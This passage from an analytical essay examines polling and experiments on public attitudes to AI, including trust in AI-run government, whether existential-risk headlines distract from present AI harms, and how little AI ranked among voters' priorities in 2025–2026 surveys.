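Loss of control may be a large part of the objection. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had 1,198 people in Britain read about officials or AI handling taxes, welfare and bail. Compared with reading about officials doing the work, reading about AI's benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but also raised the feeling of having lost control from 4.14 to 4.5. When the researchers added a warning that the government could become dependent on AI and lose the staff it would need to work without it, that feeling rose to 5.43 and trust fell below 3.21.

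The dependency warning resembles part of the concern about runaway AI, because it describes a system that people can no longer easily remove. But the experiment doesn't show that people fear such a system more than bad officials. The version about humans described how officials work now, without a matching warning that they might take bribes or make careless mistakes.

### What a fair test would need

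A fair test would offer people a politician and an AI system for the same office, with the same powers and the same record. Researchers would randomly assign each respondent a politician who was able and honest, incompetent, or corrupt. If AI gained support mainly against the incompetent and corrupt politicians, fear of bad leaders would be the likely reason. If it did just as well against the able and honest one, the reason would have to be something else, such as a liking for technology.

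A survey would need to tell respondents who sets the AI system's goals and whether voters could remove it, as they can a corrupt minister. It would also need to offer a "don't know" option and another way to reject politicians, such as filling the seat with an ordinary citizen chosen by lot. If most supporters of AI switched to the lottery once it was available, their first answer was probably a protest against politicians. To check whether people simply want fewer politicians, researchers could ask a random half of the sample about abolishing some seats and the other half about giving those seats to AI.

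Elections are a harder test than surveys because people who vote for an AI candidate give up the chance to vote for someone else. In Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo with 150,000 people, a candidate called AI Mayor lost support in successive elections and received 516 votes in 2022. A single fringe candidate is weak evidence about support for AI government in general, but the result shows no sign of hidden demand for it.

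## Whether fear of AI crowds out other worries or moves votes

Few people vote for an AI candidate, but fear of AI could still affect politics. It might draw attention away from other dangers, as some critics of warnings about runaway AI believe, or change how people vote.

### The claim that runaway AI is a distraction

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry, made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year, and complained that too much AI research comes from corporate labs or from academics with industry funding. Such critics want people to focus on harms such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation, most of which are misuse or faults in ordinary products.

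One version of the argument is that warnings about extinction increase hype about AI and investment in it, which keeps people from dealing with present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps. ChatGPT may have set off the investment, which may then have made people worry about extinction, rather than the other way around. Hype also need not hide present harms, because AI companies worry a great deal about harms that could damage their brands. The paper accepts, however, that executives who resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

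The claim that fear of AI crowds out other worries can be about the public or about institutions. People who read about extinction may stop caring about biased software, or they may care as much as ever while governments and funders spend their time and money on extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who make the claim about institutions, arguing that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. Surveys of the public can test only the claim about the public.

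### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran that test in three studies with 10,800 people from Prolific. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each study, one group read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the writing quality would be the same across topics.

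Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how the answers of people who had read about threats to humanity differed from those of the control group.

| What participants judged | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
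| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

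A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

Reading the headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was modest, equivalent to about one person in four moving up a step on the five-point scale. If fear of catastrophe distracted people from AI's present harms, the headlines should have reduced concern about those harms. Six of the seven effects on that concern are instead positive, although only one of those is clearly more than chance.

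The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May, which only just misses the threshold and is what the critics predicted. But the June study did not repeat it. That study's unadjusted p-value (0.45) implies a 95% interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the one in May. Half the May participants were British and all the June participants were American, so the drop could have been a British reaction. If the Americans in May had not reacted at all, though, the Britons would have had to drop by more than 0.8 points after reading five headlines, which seems a lot.

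In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought the present harms were more likely. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes this as people being more worried about present harms. That goes a little beyond the questions, which were about capability, likelihood and impact, because someone can think biased hiring software is much more likely than extinction and still worry more about extinction.

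A bigger problem with using ratings to test for distraction is that people can rate every danger highly. The critics argue that attention is limited, so more for one danger means less for another. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank AI's effects, which is a tougher test. They write that present harms remained top priorities, but their article gives no figures from the rankings.

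Participants also read the headlines once and answered immediately. Months of alarming news could have a different effect, either because the message sinks in or because people tire of it. The experiments could not show what happens when newspapers have room for only one story about AI and choose one about extinction, since readers can't worry about other harms if they never hear of them. Hoes worded the conclusion more carefully than the article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

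### Whether it crowds out worry about leaders

We learn even less about leaders from the experiments. Hoes and Gilardi measured the importance of "other societal issues", which might have included something close to corruption, but the article has no results for it. Researchers could easily run a direct test by showing a random half of respondents the same headlines about AI, then asking everyone how much they fear corrupt or incompetent leaders.

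Without such a test, the best available check is whether worry about government fell when news about runaway AI increased. It fell little, if at all. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who named the government, Congress or politicians as the top problem in Gallup's open question peaked at 32% in January 2026 and stayed high. It was 30% in September, the month of the resignation at Anthropic. Other news may have raised worry about government at the same time, so this is only weak evidence against crowding out.

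Another poll supports the same conclusion. In Echelon Insights' *October 2025 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2025), 27% of likely voters picked political corruption as the biggest or second-biggest issue facing the country, from a list that did not include AI. By June 2026 the company had added AI to the list, and 29% picked corruption. But almost nobody chose AI, so it could hardly have taken many answers from corruption.

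### Likely extinction, low priority

In The Argument's poll of early summer 2026, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain and his colleagues highlight the 25% of voters who thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

These figures also show that the belief had little effect on voters' priorities. If 27% of voters expected extinction, and 25% expected it but did not rank AI in their top two priorities, then only about 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. The table divides the sample into these groups.

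| Voters | Share of all voters (%) | AI in top two (% of all voters) | AI in top two (% of the group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 27 | 2 | about 7 |
| Everyone else | 73 | 4 | about 5 |

People who thought AI was likely to kill everyone were barely more likely than other voters to put AI among their top two priorities, and the difference could come from rounding or chance. Most of the voters who did so did not think extinction was likely, so they presumably had another reason, such as jobs.

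The Argument's headline that these 25% "don't care" is too strong, because someone who ranks AI third, behind rent and healthcare, still cares about it. A limit of two issues also excludes others that plainly matter to people. In May 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, 6% of likely voters in competitive congressional districts chose the war as one of two top priorities for Congress, according to Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026).

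Still, complaints about government fall much less under the same limit. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) is the closest match to The Argument's poll because it took place about a week later and combined voters' first and second choices. Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) includes the same question a month later.

| Poll | Corruption (%) | State of, or threats to, democracy (%) | AI (%) |
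|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May | 28 | 20 | 2 |
| Echelon Insights, June | 29 | 22 | 4 |
| Puck, July | 30 | 19 | 4 |

In June, corruption was second only to the cost of living (46%) and led AI by 25 points. That lead is far outside sampling error for a poll of 1,012 respondents with a published margin of error of 3.7 points. The 4% for AI includes people worried about their jobs or their children's homework, so runaway AI must score even lower. Even so, more voters in the same poll thought AI would do humanity more harm than good (43%) than thought the opposite (36%).

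Complaints about government look even more common when we add up first choices, which cannot overlap. In the Navigator survey, corruption (15%), threats to democracy (12%), government overreach (6%) and the integrity of elections (5%) total 38%, more than inflation and jobs together (23%). Many of these complaints are about institutions, but even if only a quarter were about bad leaders, they would still far outnumber complaints about AI.

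Open-ended questions give similar results. When Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters in June to name the most important political issue, 12% gave answers categorized as "Politics" and 8% named Donald Trump. AI had no category of its own, though the word "political" may have discouraged people from mentioning it. In July, Pew asked voters what they wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. Government ethics and reform ranked second, at 9%, behind the economy, and AI was not among the main answers (Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026)).

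Americans may be unusual in this. In a 2025 Gallup poll of 108 countries, about a third of Americans named politics and government as their country's top problem, a higher share than anywhere except Taiwan (AP, *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows*, 2026). About 4 in 10 of those aged 35 and over gave that answer, compared with 2 in 10 younger Americans, who were more likely to name the economy. A gap as wide as the one Echelon found might not appear in a country with calmer politics.

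### The autumn of 2026

All of those polls predate September's alarm about AI. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. This figure isn't comparable to the earlier 4%, because Pew asked about each issue separately. The shares for its 16 issues add up to 823%, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. The economy ranked first at 84%, and AI ranked eleventh, between gun policy (45%) and the size of the federal government (43%).

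Concern about leaders ranks above or below AI in Pew's list depending on which item is used to measure it. "The future of democracy" came second, at 73%, with large majorities in both parties. "Investigations into Trump and his administration" got 36%, less than AI, because 63% of Democratic voters but only 7% of Republican voters called it very important. The democracy item, like Chapman's item on corrupt officials, does not name a culprit, so voters in both parties can choose it.

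Another autumn poll may have put AI higher. Kauno diena's *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, a Lithuanian newspaper's guide to the midterm elections, reports that Emerson's September poll found AI regulation among the most important factors in voters' decisions, along with the war in Iran, jobs and petrol prices, but it gives no percentage for AI. None of these autumn questions matches the summer ones, so they cannot show whether AI became a bigger voting issue in September.

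AI seems more likely to move votes through opposition to local data centres than through fear of extinction. In Pew's October report, 61% of voters disliked political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and 8% liked them. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, dislike was about three times as common as approval. Echelon Insights found in June that 62% would oppose a data centre for AI in their community, while 53% would oppose one for online searches and video. So AI adds to the opposition, but most of it would exist anyway. Most people believed that data centres strain the power grid (78%) and use too much of the local water supply (74%).

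### Messages that might move people

Campaigners have tried to find out which fears about AI would get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey from October 2025 in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw four random messages at a time, 15 times over, and chose the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. This method, which pollsters call maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly. Each respondent saw each message about three times on average.

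Messages about jobs scored highest and those about existential risk lowest. The three messages about children also did very well, all to about the same degree, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

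Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence can pull down its average. This happened to mental health, where a line about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt reality lowered the score. Without that line, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst equally often. Better sentences about extinction might also have scored higher. The scores are relative, so existential risk could come last among the six themes whether all of them motivate people or none do. The researchers did not measure whether anyone signed anything.

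Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to do that. They take extinction seriously, so they had no reason to discredit the idea. But the result supports their recommended strategy of campaigning on jobs and children first and hoping that the resulting laws also guard against catastrophe. Their test took place before the break-ins and resignations of 2026 made runaway AI a news story, so only a repeat could show whether existential risk would still come last.

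### Why a feared outcome can matter so little

The explanation with the most evidence is that people see the danger as distant. Rethink Priorities' respondents were much less likely to expect extinction within 10 years than within 50, and a voter who expects it in 2070 can reasonably put this year's prices first. The best evidence that timing affects which problems people name is Yeager and colleagues' experiment, in which far more people named the environment when asked about the world's future. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on AI.

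Jain similarly argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. He points to abortion, where polls did not show how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. Consistent with this, voters in The Argument's poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are the most exposed to AI. But those industries differ from others in many ways, so exposure may not be the reason.

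There is little evidence that people see no point in voting on AI because they feel the danger is beyond anyone's control. Most voters want the government to regulate AI, which would be odd if they thought it was hopeless. A 2025 Fox News poll found that Democrats had much less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to do so. Yet in autumn 2026, Democrats were more likely to call AI very important to their vote (54%, compared with 34% of Republicans). If fatalism kept people from voting on AI, we would expect the opposite pattern, though comparing parties cannot establish what individuals think.

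AI is also hard to vote on if the parties look the same on it, because even a voter who is terrified of runaway AI then has to choose on some other basis. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI. The next highest figure among the issues in the survey was 33%, for the budget deficit. This shows that one condition that would limit AI's influence on votes is present, but not that its influence would grow if one party took a clear stand. An experiment with invented candidates could test that.

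Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay little attention to dangers that don't resemble anything in their own lives. They admit that they have no direct evidence that any of these applies to AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is a counterexample to the first explanation, because it did affect public opinion. The researchers reply that millions of viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. But if familiarity can overcome people's reluctance to think about death, unfamiliarity may be the main explanation in the case of AI.

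They also suggest that many people see AI as part of a system that already works against them. If so, the figures for other issues may include some worry about AI. Someone who thinks politicians let technology companies do as they please could choose "political corruption" from Echelon's list, and someone who expects to be replaced by software could choose "jobs and the economy". Pollsters could check this by finding people who think extinction is likely but don't put AI in their top two issues, and asking them what they chose instead and why.
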